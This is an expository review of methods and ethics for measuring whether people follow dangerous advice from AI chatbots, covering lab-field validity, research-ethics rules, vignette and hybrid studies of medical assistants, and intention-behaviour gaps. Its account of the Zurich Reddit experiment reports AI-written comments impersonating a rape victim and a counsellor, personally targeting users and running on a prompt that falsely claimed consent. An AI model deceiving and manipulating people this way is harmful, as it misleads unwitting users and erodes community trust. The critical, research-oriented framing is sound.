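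These correlations mostly show that effects that are larger in the laboratory tend to be larger outside it. They would be just as high if every field effect were a quarter the size of the laboratory one. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects were nearly identical in average size, though individual pairs often differed by as much as the average effect. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* found a clear gap across 203 pairs of work-related results, where the average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. The correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.61, weaker than earlier comparisons had suggested, although it was higher for decisions and attitudes than for most other outcomes.

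When researchers ran parallel experiments in the lab and the field, the results look similar. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two, which still held after the corrections in the paper's later *Errata*. But it comes from only 21 pairs, and Coppock and Green warn that selective reporting and researchers' haphazard choice of comparisons may have distorted it.

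*Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality?* (Baumeister, 2020) argues that experiments are excellent for establishing that an effect exists but mostly useless for predicting its size in normal life, partly because experimenters screen out other influences on people. A participant who reads a warning has little else to attend to, while a user at home may be tired, in pain or in a hurry. *Using communication to boost vaccination* (Kappes, Toma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight large programmes that sent people messages about routine vaccinations. Two produced statistically significant increases in vaccination rates, but of only 0.59 and 0.16 percentage points, and the paper advises agencies to expect smaller effects than academic studies report.

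All this evidence is biased towards topics where a safe substitute was least necessary, because researchers can compare laboratory and field results only for behaviour they were able to study in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI system, and stating what further evidence would justify a wider claim.

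### When nobody follows the advice

Even if none of the 300 people in a test follows the dangerous advice, other people might. If 1% of people would follow it, the chance that all 300 participants refrained would be about 5% (0.99^300). If the rate were 0.5%, the chance would be about 22%.

Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut for this calculation called the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a study of n people finds no cases of a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. With 300 people the limit is 1%, which would mean 10,000 people following the advice if a million received it. The true rate may be far lower. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, researchers would need 30,000 participants, none of whom followed the advice. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if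 only 30 of the 300 were over 70, the limit for that age group is about 10%. These limits apply to how often people would follow the advice in the test, which may differ from how often they would in real life.

Warnings are also harder to test when few people follow the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a warning halves the share of people who follow the advice, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 80 people per group if the share falls from 40% to 20%, about 430 if it falls from 10% to 5%, and about 4,700 if it falls from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers therefore have a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to use milder advice that more people will follow, but they then face the problem of extrapolating to more dangerous advice again.

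A very low rate above zero is also hard to interpret. If 3 of 300 people in an online study choose the dangerous option, the measured following rate is 1%, whether those three believed the advice or clicked through without reading it.

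## When exposing people to bad advice is permissible

Some participants in a direct test of dangerous advice would get hurt. To detect whether a warning halves the share of people who follow the advice, from 1% to 0.5%, researchers might give the advice to 4,700 people with the warning and 4,700 without it. If the warning had that effect, 23 or 24 people in the first group and about 47 in the second would follow the advice, so the researchers would have put about 70 people in danger.

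The argument against such a test has three premises:

1. Researchers are responsible for harm they cause to participants.
2. Dangerous advice probably causes serious harm to people who carry it out.
3. Telling participants beforehand what is wrong with the advice would prevent the harm, but it would also spoil the measurement, because few people follow advice they know to be dangerous.

If all three premises are true, a direct test is either harmful or useless. In a direct test, participants would act on a false belief that the researchers had supplied. The researchers could therefore hardly deny responsibility for the result, even if someone disputes the first premise by saying that an adult who swallows a chemical on a chatbot's advice has made their own decision.

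The third premise explains why medical researchers can get fully informed consent in cases where researchers studying bad advice can't. In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers with a disease, usually one they know how to treat. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) applies the term to social research. A volunteer in a malaria trial can know everything about the infection, because the parasite will multiply anyway. But people won't follow a tip they know is dangerous, so getting their fully informed consent would ruin a direct test.

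A vaguer warning is sometimes enough. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for claims that might be false. The consent form told participants that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy went through a structured correction before leaving. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ethics committee deemed the studies exempt. This approach works for beliefs, which researchers can at least try to correct afterwards, but it would not work if someone took a toxic dose despite the consent form.

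Each safe method avoids one of the premises. Hypothetical scenarios, harmless stand-in tasks, sandboxes and staged emergencies remove the harm. Researchers who follow up with real users don't cause the harm, because the advice came from a product those people were already using. Deception avoids spoiling the measurement because researchers explain the study only afterwards. But a deceived participant can still take a real pill, so researchers have to combine deception with a method that removes the harm.

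### What the rules allow

In the United States, research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in the 1970s. The report, available on the US Department of Health and Human Services page *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them and protecting those who are less able to decide. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

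The commission also lets researchers withhold information from participants if the study cannot work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing when appropriate. A test of dangerous advice could meet the conditions on necessity and debriefing, but not the one on risk. Researchers may therefore hide which of a chatbot's answers is wrong, but they must tell participants that acting on the wrong answer could put someone in hospital.

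The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, defines *minimal risk* as expected harm or discomfort that is no more likely or severe than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). An institutional review board (IRB), a US ethics committee, may approve a riskier study if the researchers keep the risks as low as they can and the benefits and knowledge gained justify them. But participants then need to know the risks, and warning them spoils the measurement again.

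The US definition does not specify whose daily life it means. Canada's national policy on research ethics, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, compares a study's risks with those in the parts of participants' own everyday lives that relate to the research. For someone who asks a chatbot about medicines every day, the comparison includes the chatbot's usual mistakes, but it still would not permit advice worse than what the person usually gets. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst seems stricter than Belmont about disclosure. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she argues that taking part in a study is a service to others, so researchers must tell participants about the risks even when they are low.

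Many tests of harmless bad advice can avoid most of this review in the US. The Common Rule exempts *benign behavioural interventions* on adults who agree to them beforehand, if the study also meets a condition on confidentiality. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples include playing an online game and dividing a small sum of cash with someone else. Studies that mislead people about their purpose must meet an extra condition.

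*A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2017), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, explains that the intervention has to be brief but the data collection does not. Researchers could show people a wrong answer about art history for ten minutes and then spend much longer asking them about it. A month of conversations with a chatbot that recommends unsafe doses would be too long and too harmful to count as a benign behavioral intervention.

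The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. A company that uses its own money to compare two versions of a chatbot may fall outside it, even if one version gives worse medical advice.

### Whether a study adds any risk

Chatbots already give bad advice to people outside studies. When the bromide patient's doctors asked ChatGPT what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. If people will get such answers anyway, a researcher who supplies one and watches what happens might seem to add no danger. The Common Rule gives this argument some support, since it tells IRBs to consider only the risks that result from the research, not those of treatments people would have received without it.

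But the objection works only when a study leaves people's exposure unchanged, and a direct test would increase it. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in every 1,000 people who ask about a medicine. If researchers show that answer to 1,000 participants, about 999 of them see advice they would not otherwise have seen, and any harm to them results from the research.

Researchers could instead leave the chatbot as it is and add a warning for a random half of its users. This wouldn't expose anyone to additional dangerous advice, and it might make some people safer. The harm to unwarned users would come from the product. Observing that harm is much easier to justify than causing it, but the researchers may still have a duty to step in.

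The Tuskegee syphilis study, which the Belmont Report uses as an example, shows why researchers have a duty to correct dangerous advice. Researchers used poor Black men in the rural US to study how syphilis progresses without treatment. Although they did not cause the disease, they wronged the men by withholding effective treatment long after it became generally available, so as not to interrupt the project. A researcher who reads in a live chat that someone plans to take a toxic dose can correct the advice with one message, and wanting clean data is a poor reason not to send it. The duty is weaker if the researcher receives anonymous logs months later and has no way to reach anyone. Researchers can also reasonably withhold a warning from some users while nobody knows whether it helps, but this does not excuse staying silent about an answer they know could poison someone.

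Another problem with the objection is who would be in the study. People who take medical questions to a chatbot may include many who cannot afford a doctor. The Belmont Report warns against choosing participants because they are easily available, in a compromised position or easy to manipulate. A study of who follows bad advice comes close to measuring how easy people are to manipulate, so the most informative participants are often those with the strongest claim to protection. The report does allow research that relates directly to a burdened group's own situation. That could include testing whether a warning works for uninsured patients, but not recruiting them because they agree to take part more often.

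People may dislike a study even when it adds no risk. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often rated a randomised comparison of two policies as inappropriate, even when they thought it appropriate to impose either policy on everyone without testing it. In *Critical Condition*, however, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it.

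Both papers imply that a study that gave people dangerous advice would be unpopular, because hardly anyone approves of the advice. They disagree about experiments that compare acceptable options, such as two wordings of a warning. Neither settles whether such an experiment is right, but researchers shouldn't assume that users who tolerate a product will tolerate an experiment on it.

### The University of Zurich experiment

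Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran a field experiment on how well a language model could change people's minds. They used AI to write comments (1,783, according to The Decoder) on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users didn't know that they were in a study or that an AI was involved. This gave the experiment the realism that a direct test of dangerous advice would need, though the researchers were not giving such advice.

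According to the forum moderators' announcement, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A second model guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the comments could target them personally. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, this model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

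The researchers' defence partly resembles the claim that a study adds no risk. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the topic was important enough to justify it. Belmont's standards require more than a good reason for secrecy. The report describes people who agree to join a study without knowing all its features, and these users had not agreed to join any study.

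The university's ethics committee reviewed the experiment in advance as one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow the platform's rules.

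The moderators also say that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. Under the Common Rule, an IRB can require changes to a proposed study or refuse to approve it, and researchers normally need approval before they alter an approved study.

The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators filed a complaint. The university's ethics commission replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It considered the risks minimal and the insights important, so it thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The moderators told the forum's users in late April, and the reaction was fierce. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

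According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were therefore responsible. It opened an internal investigation and promised stricter review, including coordinating with online communities before future experiments.

Nobody has shown that a particular user suffered lasting harm, partly because the study had no way to find out. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, thought the users' reactions were themselves evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with humans. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, argues that individual consent may not cover harm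 to a community. It suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community, disclosing AI authorship and banning impersonation.

The researchers read each comment for harm but still posted the invented story of a rape survivor, presumably because they were checking the content and not the lie about who was speaking. A forum would be an even worse place to test dangerous advice. Anyone can read a public thread, so someone outside the study could follow a bad tip, and the researchers would have no way to correct it.

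### Protecting the people who take part

Researchers can start by excluding people the study is likely to hurt. Kim, Lim and colleagues did this in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), where graduates of regional South Korean universities tried to provoke a chatbot into repeating prejudices about people like them. The recruitment notice warned of offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. The researchers gave applicants a questionnaire on trauma symptoms, excluded seven who reported signs such as disturbed sleep or hypervigilance, and sent those seven information about counselling. They then selected 20 people and measured their mood and self-esteem before and after the session. Participants still reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, though they also reported a greater sense of agency.

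Screening participants can make a study underestimate how often people follow dangerous advice, because it may remove those most likely to follow it. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are in a crisis and follow a piece of bad advice 20% of the time, while everyone else follows it 2% of the time. The rate among all users is 3.8%, but a study that screens out people in crisis will find 2%. Researchers should report whom they excluded and not present the result as the rate for all users.

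During the study, someone can watch the conversations live and step in, with an automatic filter to catch harmful replies. The Common Rule requires a plan for monitoring data for participants' safety where appropriate. It helps to decide in advance what will end a session, such as a participant writing that they have taken something, and what will pause the whole study. For example, suppose researchers expect 1 participant in 100 to become badly distressed, and 3 of the first 50 do. If the expected rate were right, the chance of seeing at least 3 would be only about 1.4%, which would be a good reason to pause. An IRB can also suspend a study after unexpected serious harm.

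Researchers can get close to measuring real behaviour by blocking only the last step. For example, they could let participants order a product from a dummy shop that never ships anything, and count the orders. This prevents harm only during the study. The bromide patient got his supply online, and a participant who still believes the advice could do the same afterwards. Researchers need to correct the advice before participants leave, check that they have understood the correction, and give them someone to contact if they later feel unwell or upset.

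Long studies with chatbots need more than this, because participants can grow attached to the adviser. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions chat once a week with a plain chatbot. Participants rated it lower than their own companions, and the gap widened in the second week, but on most measures it began to narrow from about the third. Hwang and colleagues warn that harmful reliance can develop quickly and that the usual right to withdraw does not protect participants enough. They propose that chatbots in future studies monitor each participant for signs of harm and guide them towards disengaging if the risk becomes too high. Ideally, the system would also alert the researchers in real time.

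In a study of dangerous advice, this kind of safeguard would intervene just before the behaviour that researchers want to count. Researchers could count the interventions instead. A participant who writes "I'm going to take it tonight" would be recorded as intending to follow the advice and would get help at once. The count would include some people who would have changed their minds, and it would miss anyone who acted without telling the chatbot.

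## Asking people what they would do

A vignette briefly describes an imagined situation and asks participants what they would do in it. Vignettes are safe, and they are cheap enough for researchers to recruit more than a thousand people, which helps when few would follow the advice.

### How researchers build a vignette

A vignette study has a scenario, advice that varies at random between participants, a scale for the answers and a comparison group. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used a scenario in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. The 1,269 participants read an exchange in which either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor" advised for or against sacrificing one person to save five. They then judged whether pushing the stranger was right.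 Of those who read a reasoned answer from ChatGPT, 70% judged pushing the stranger right if the answer was in favour of the sacrifice, and 27% did if it was against.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to read one of the answers, so the difference in advice explains the gap of 43 percentage points. However, no participant judged the case without advice, so researchers can't separate the effect of advice to push from the effect of advice not to. A study of dangerous advice needs a baseline group that doesn't receive that advice.

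Studies can also compare the same kind of advice from different sources. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed lay people answers to medical questions from an online forum, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Four physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants reported a high tendency to follow the model's low-accuracy answers, about as high as for the doctors' answers. Without the doctors' answers, it would have looked as if people were especially inclined to follow AI advice. "Low accuracy" also included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so many of them may not have been dangerous.

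The scenario can be about the participant or somebody else. Participants asked "Should Anna take this?" give an opinion about what is good for Anna, and people may recommend more caution to others than they practise themselves. Wording such as "You have a headache" comes closer to measuring the participant's own behaviour. A good scenario also includes some irrelevant details, because real patients have to work out which of their symptoms matter.

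The wording of a question determines which step between advice and harm it measures. "Is this advice accurate?" measures belief, and "How likely would you be to follow it?" measures intention. Researchers can also ask people to choose from a list of actions, such as taking the full dose, taking less, asking a pharmacist first or doing nothing. This measures a hypothetical choice and shows whether people would check the advice or follow only part of it, which a scale from "unlikely" to "likely" would miss.

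The list should also let people say that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 36% of answers were "I don't know" when participants had no access to AI. Such answers almost disappeared when participants could consult an AI. A later experiment with 310 people found much the same, even though every AI answer was wrong. A vignette that forces everyone to choose can't show when the chatbot has led unsure people to form an opinion.

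Researchers usually discard participants who were not paying attention. Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who could afterwards identify their adviser and recall the advice. This gives a cleaner test of the advice, but it probably overstates how much the advice would influence people who skim.

### Questioning a real assistant about an imagined problem

In an ordinary vignette, the researcher writes the whole conversation, but real users choose their own questions and may leave out the fact that makes an answer dangerous. Some researchers therefore have participants ask a working assistant about an imaginary problem and then say what they would do next. Experts judge how dangerous that action would be.

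In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) asked 54 people what they would do after consulting the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. In a laboratory, each participant was given two medication problems and one emergency per assistant. In one problem, the participant had a headache, a nut allergy and asthma, was taking a blood thinner, and wanted to know what to take. Participants read the problem, handed back the description and questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. A researcher then asked what they would do.

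A doctor and a pharmacist rated each potentially harmful answer on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death). They assumed the worst case, including that the person might repeat the action over time. Participants attempted 394 tasks with complete data and settled on an action in 168 of them. Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm and 27 (16%) could have killed someone, or 12% and 7% of all attempted tasks. The shares of all tasks are lower because they include the many tasks in which the assistant gave too little help to cause harm. Alexa failed in 92% of its tasks and led to only two potentially harmful actions. Siri led to 27 such actions, and participants also said they were most likely to follow its recommendations.

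These figures include cases in which the assistant gave no advice, so they are not rates of following dangerous advice. One participant told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that they could drink until ten. Another asked Alexa to define ginseng and then Coumadin, a blood thinner, and decided after hearing the definitions that it was safe to take both. Bickmore and colleagues examined 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone for 13, the participant alone for 20 and both for 11. Most often, the participant had left something out, and the assistant had correctly answered the incomplete question.

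The study also had no baseline, and some participants may have believed from the start that ginseng was harmless. The problems were deliberately too hard for the assistants, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary questions led to harm, even in 2018. The study is still a useful model because it recorded a specific action and clinicians graded it, while most later experiments collected only participants' ratings.

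In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) gained more control by replacing the working assistant with four simulated ones. A researcher played harmful replies from the earlier study through these assistants. Each of the 32 participants read out a set question and heard the assistant repeat it correctly or in garbled form before giving the harmful advice. Half of the replies ended with a warning not to act before talking to a doctor.

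People who heard their question repeated correctly were more likely to say they would follow the advice. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The p-value of 0.04 fits a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. The warning had a much clearer effect, making people far more likely to say they would contact a health professional first. But the warning had just told them to do that, so some may have been repeating it back to the researcher, and it's unclear how many would have contacted one.

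*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a much larger experiment of the hybrid kind. The team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. After small pilot studies, the team rewrote the scenarios to address participants as "you". Participants consulted one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Everyone then chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

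Given the full scenario and no human user, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group, who used a search engine, chose the right response about as often and was better at naming conditions. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Without a control group, researchers might have blamed the chatbots for all the wrong choices.

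Participants often failed to take up good advice. Each chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in at least 65% of its conversations, but participants went on to name one only about half as often. Participants were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad. Of the conditions the chatbots raised, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those participants listed at the end.

The chatbots made their own mistakes in this experiment, which makes the bad advice realistic but hard to study systematically. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, which correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. To find out how many people would follow the second recommendation, researchers would have to give it to many participants on purpose. Bean and colleagues point out that a vignette leaves out the urgency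 and stress of having the symptoms. They collected their data in 2024, and current chatbots are much stronger, but people may not use them any better.

### What the 2026 experiments on health advice measured

Several experiments from 2026 varied the advice or the way the chatbot delivered it. They help explain what makes bad advice believable, but most measured only whether people believed it.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, measured both whether people believed chatbot advice and whether they would follow it. They showed 115 people 15 replies, ten accurate and five inaccurate, about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to follow the advice ranged from 4.3 to 5.9 for the accurate replies and from 2.4 to 3.8 for the inaccurate ones. Participants could therefore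 often tell the difference, but 36% of them agreed that one inaccurate reply, which attributed the headache with disturbed vision to "eye strain or dehydration", was accurate.

The chatbot's tone made little difference. Participants rated three inaccurate replies written in a confident tone as sounding less confident than any accurate reply written in a tentative tone. They may have been rating how plausible the advice was. Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% for replies without one.

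The design limits what these comparisons can show. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the replies without a clinician. They also did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, so the effect of a disclaimer can't be separated from the effect of the reply's other content. Every participant saw three replies to each problem, in a fixed order, and seeing a good reply may have made the mistake in a bad one easier to spot than it would be at home, where people often see only one answer.

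*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) examined how people judge advice that goes against common sense. The 1,502 US participants read advice that a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT gave to a fictional patient. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to go to the emergency room, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated how credible the advice was and whether the patient should take it, so the study measured belief. They were less willing to recommend the counterintuitive advice, by 0.41 points on a four-point scale for chest discomfort and by 0.16 points for a low-risk question about diet. The size of this difference did not depend on who gave the advice.

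All the advice in the experiment was accurate, so the results do not show how people respond to dangerous advice. They do suggest that common sense partly protects people from advice that sounds strange, especially when the risk is obvious. Common sense would protect them much less from dangerous advice that sounds sensible, and it could also put them off correct advice. Researchers who want to rank dangerous recommendations by how many people would follow them should therefore vary both how natural the advice sounds and how much harm it would do.

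In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, people found false information from an AI assistant more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The 477 participants put a health question to an assistant that gave false information in a more or less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to Penn State's report on the study, McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). The finding is about what people believed, not whether they would refuse chemotherapy.

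In the same experiment, one group had to click a button to check the claim, another could choose to click it, and a third saw only a small warning icon. Nearly half of those with a choice used the button. Only the people who clicked became more sceptical. Those who chose to click may have been sceptical already, because people who doubt an answer are more likely to check it. The group that had to click therefore provides better evidence that checking itself lowers belief.

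Longer warnings can also lower trust without making people surer of their own judgement. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health. The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they dealt specifically with health, but they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The study measured trust, confidence and whether people preferred chatbots to search engines for various tasks, so it could not show whether anyone would reject a particular piece of bad advice.

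These experiments place little burden on participants. Arizona State University's review board classed Landrum and colleagues' study as exempt, and the ethics committee in Bern decided that Denecke and Gabarron did not need approval. But participants may remember a false health claim after they have forgotten where they read it. Zhou and colleagues used realistic but unchecked chatbot replies, and at the end they warned participants not to rely on the replies and pointed them to verified information. Researchers who use a vignette with a toxic dose should do at least that, and should also tell participants specifically what was wrong.

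### From what people say to what they do

Psychologists have often compared intentions with later behaviour, mostly for things like exercise, condom use and cancer screening. *Intention–Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, so intentions explained about 28% of the variation in behaviour. Most of the mismatch came from people who meant to act and didn't. In the typical study that allowed the comparison, 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so.

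Vignettes can overstate or understate how many people would follow advice, depending on how many say yes. Suppose 1,000 people read some dangerous advice and 400 say they would follow it. At Sheeran's rates, 212 of those 400 would act, along with 42 of the other 600. The vignette's estimate would be 40%, while the true rate would be about 25%. If only 50 people say yes, about 27 of them would act, along with about 67 of the 950 who said no. The estimate would then be 5%, while the true rate would be about 9%, and most of the people who followed the advice would have said that they wouldn't. At these rates, the two errors cancel out when about 13% say yes.

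The 7% figure is the doubtful part of this calculation. People who don't intend to exercise may still do so because a friend asks them to, but few people who say they would refuse a toxic dose are likely to end up taking it. If only 1% of the people who said they would refuse changed their minds, the true rate in the second case would be 3.6%, and the vignette would overstate it after all. Nobody knows this percentage for seriously dangerous advice, yet the estimate depends heavily on it when few people say they would follow the advice.

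Developers who test warnings need to know whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If warnings about chatbots work similarly, developers should expect the effect on behaviour to be roughly half the effect on intentions that a vignette shows. The gap could be larger for vignettes because they ask about imaginary situations, whereas these experiments asked people about their own lives.

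What people say they would do can match what they actually do when the real decision comes soon afterward and closely resembles the question. In the malaria-charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants who were going to receive advice first said, without committing themselves, how they would split the prize. A few minutes later they made the decision that would count if they won. The published statistics imply that the first answer explained about 69% of the variation in the final donations. However, little happened in between to change anyone's mind, since the chatbot affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations. Participants may also have wanted to look consistent.

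The strongest evidence in favour of vignettes comes from Swiss votes on citizenship. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by secret ballot whether individual foreign residents could become citizens, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, asked Swiss citizens to judge imaginary applicants with the same kinds of attributes, such as country of origin. They compared the effect of each attribute in the survey with its effect in the real votes. In the most accurate version of the survey, which showed two applicants side by side, the effects differed from the real ones by about two percentage points on average.

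The match is impressive, but the real task closely resembled a vignette. Voters read a short description of a stranger and marked a ballot in private, and they gave up nothing by doing so. Some dangerous advice is similarly easy to follow moments after reading it, such as a recommendation to approve a payment or type a password into a web page. Vignettes probably predict such actions better than they predict whether someone will order a chemical, wait for it to arrive and eat it every day for three months. The Swiss comparison also covered only the effects of attributes, not the overall level of approval.

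Vignettes have predicted behaviour less accurately when the real choice involves hurting someone. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) offered people money that they could keep only by letting another person receive painful electric shocks. Of those who only imagined the choice, 64% said they would never give a shock for money, but 96% of those who believed the choice was real gave at least some shocks. Hypothetical answers came closer to real behaviour when the researchers described the situation in more detail, including how much money was at stake. A one-paragraph vignette with little detail may therefore be especially misleading.

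In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) created a real version of the trolley problem. Participants could press a button to give one mouse an electric shock, or do nothing and let five other mice receive it. No mouse got a shock, but participants didn't know that. 84% of them pressed the button, while only 66% of people who read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to written dilemmas also did not predict which of them would press it.

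Neither experiment involved advice, and in both the victim was someone other than the participant. A person who follows a chatbot's diet tip mainly risks their own health, so self-preservation could make real behaviour more cautious than a moral dilemma suggests.

### Why the errors run both ways

People understate how readily they would follow advice if admitting it would make them look foolish or cruel. They may also fail to imagine the pressures of the real situation. Nurses who predicted they would refuse a dangerous order probably believed it. A participant who reads about a toxic supplement in a quiet moment isn't in pain and hasn't spent an hour with a chatbot that seemed to understand the problem.

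People overstate their willingness to follow advice when agreeing takes no effort. Anyone can tick "very likely" next to a diet that would take months of effort if they won't have to start it. Agreeing can also save effort during the study. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, 77% judged pushing the stranger right when ChatGPT recommended it without giving a reason, and 23% when ChatGPT advised against it. Participants followed recommendations without reasons about as readily as those with reasons, and Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the human adviser rated the adviser's. Yet they found ChatGPT's identical advice more plausible, which looks like a justification they found after making their choice.

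However, adding stakes doesn't always make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* also tested paying people for accuracy. Without AI, people answered "I don't know" 17% of the time when no money was at stake and 21% of the time when it was, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI available, they gave that answer only about 1% of the time, and money did not significantly raise the figure. Some of the easy agreement in vignettes may therefore carry over to situations where people have something to lose, at least when the loss is small.

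Which error is larger probably depends on the advice. Vignettes are likely to overstate how many people would follow advice that takes effort or money, because many who say yes will never do it. They may understate the number for advice that is easy to follow but embarrassing to admit following, such as giving a caller a password.

Researchers can reduce both errors to some extent. They can ask people what specific step they would take next, instead of whether they generally agree with the advice, and describe the situation in enough detail to convey its pressures. They can avoid signalling that the advice is bad until the debriefing. They can also test mild advice by asking one random group what they would do and giving another the chance to do it. With real users, researchers can record what they intend to do and later find out what they did.

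### Using language models in place of participants

Researchers can also give a vignette to a language model, describing a person, showing the model the advice and asking what that person would do. They could repeat this thousands of times with advice that would be deadly if anyone took it. No one is at risk, and no one needs a debriefing. But it is hard to know whether the model's answers resemble those of people.

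Language models can sometimes predict the average results of surveys. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the US. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. A model this accurate could help a developer choose which of 50 warnings to test on people. But GPT-4 was predicting what people say in surveys, and a model that perfectly reproduced a vignette study would also reproduce the study's errors about what people do.

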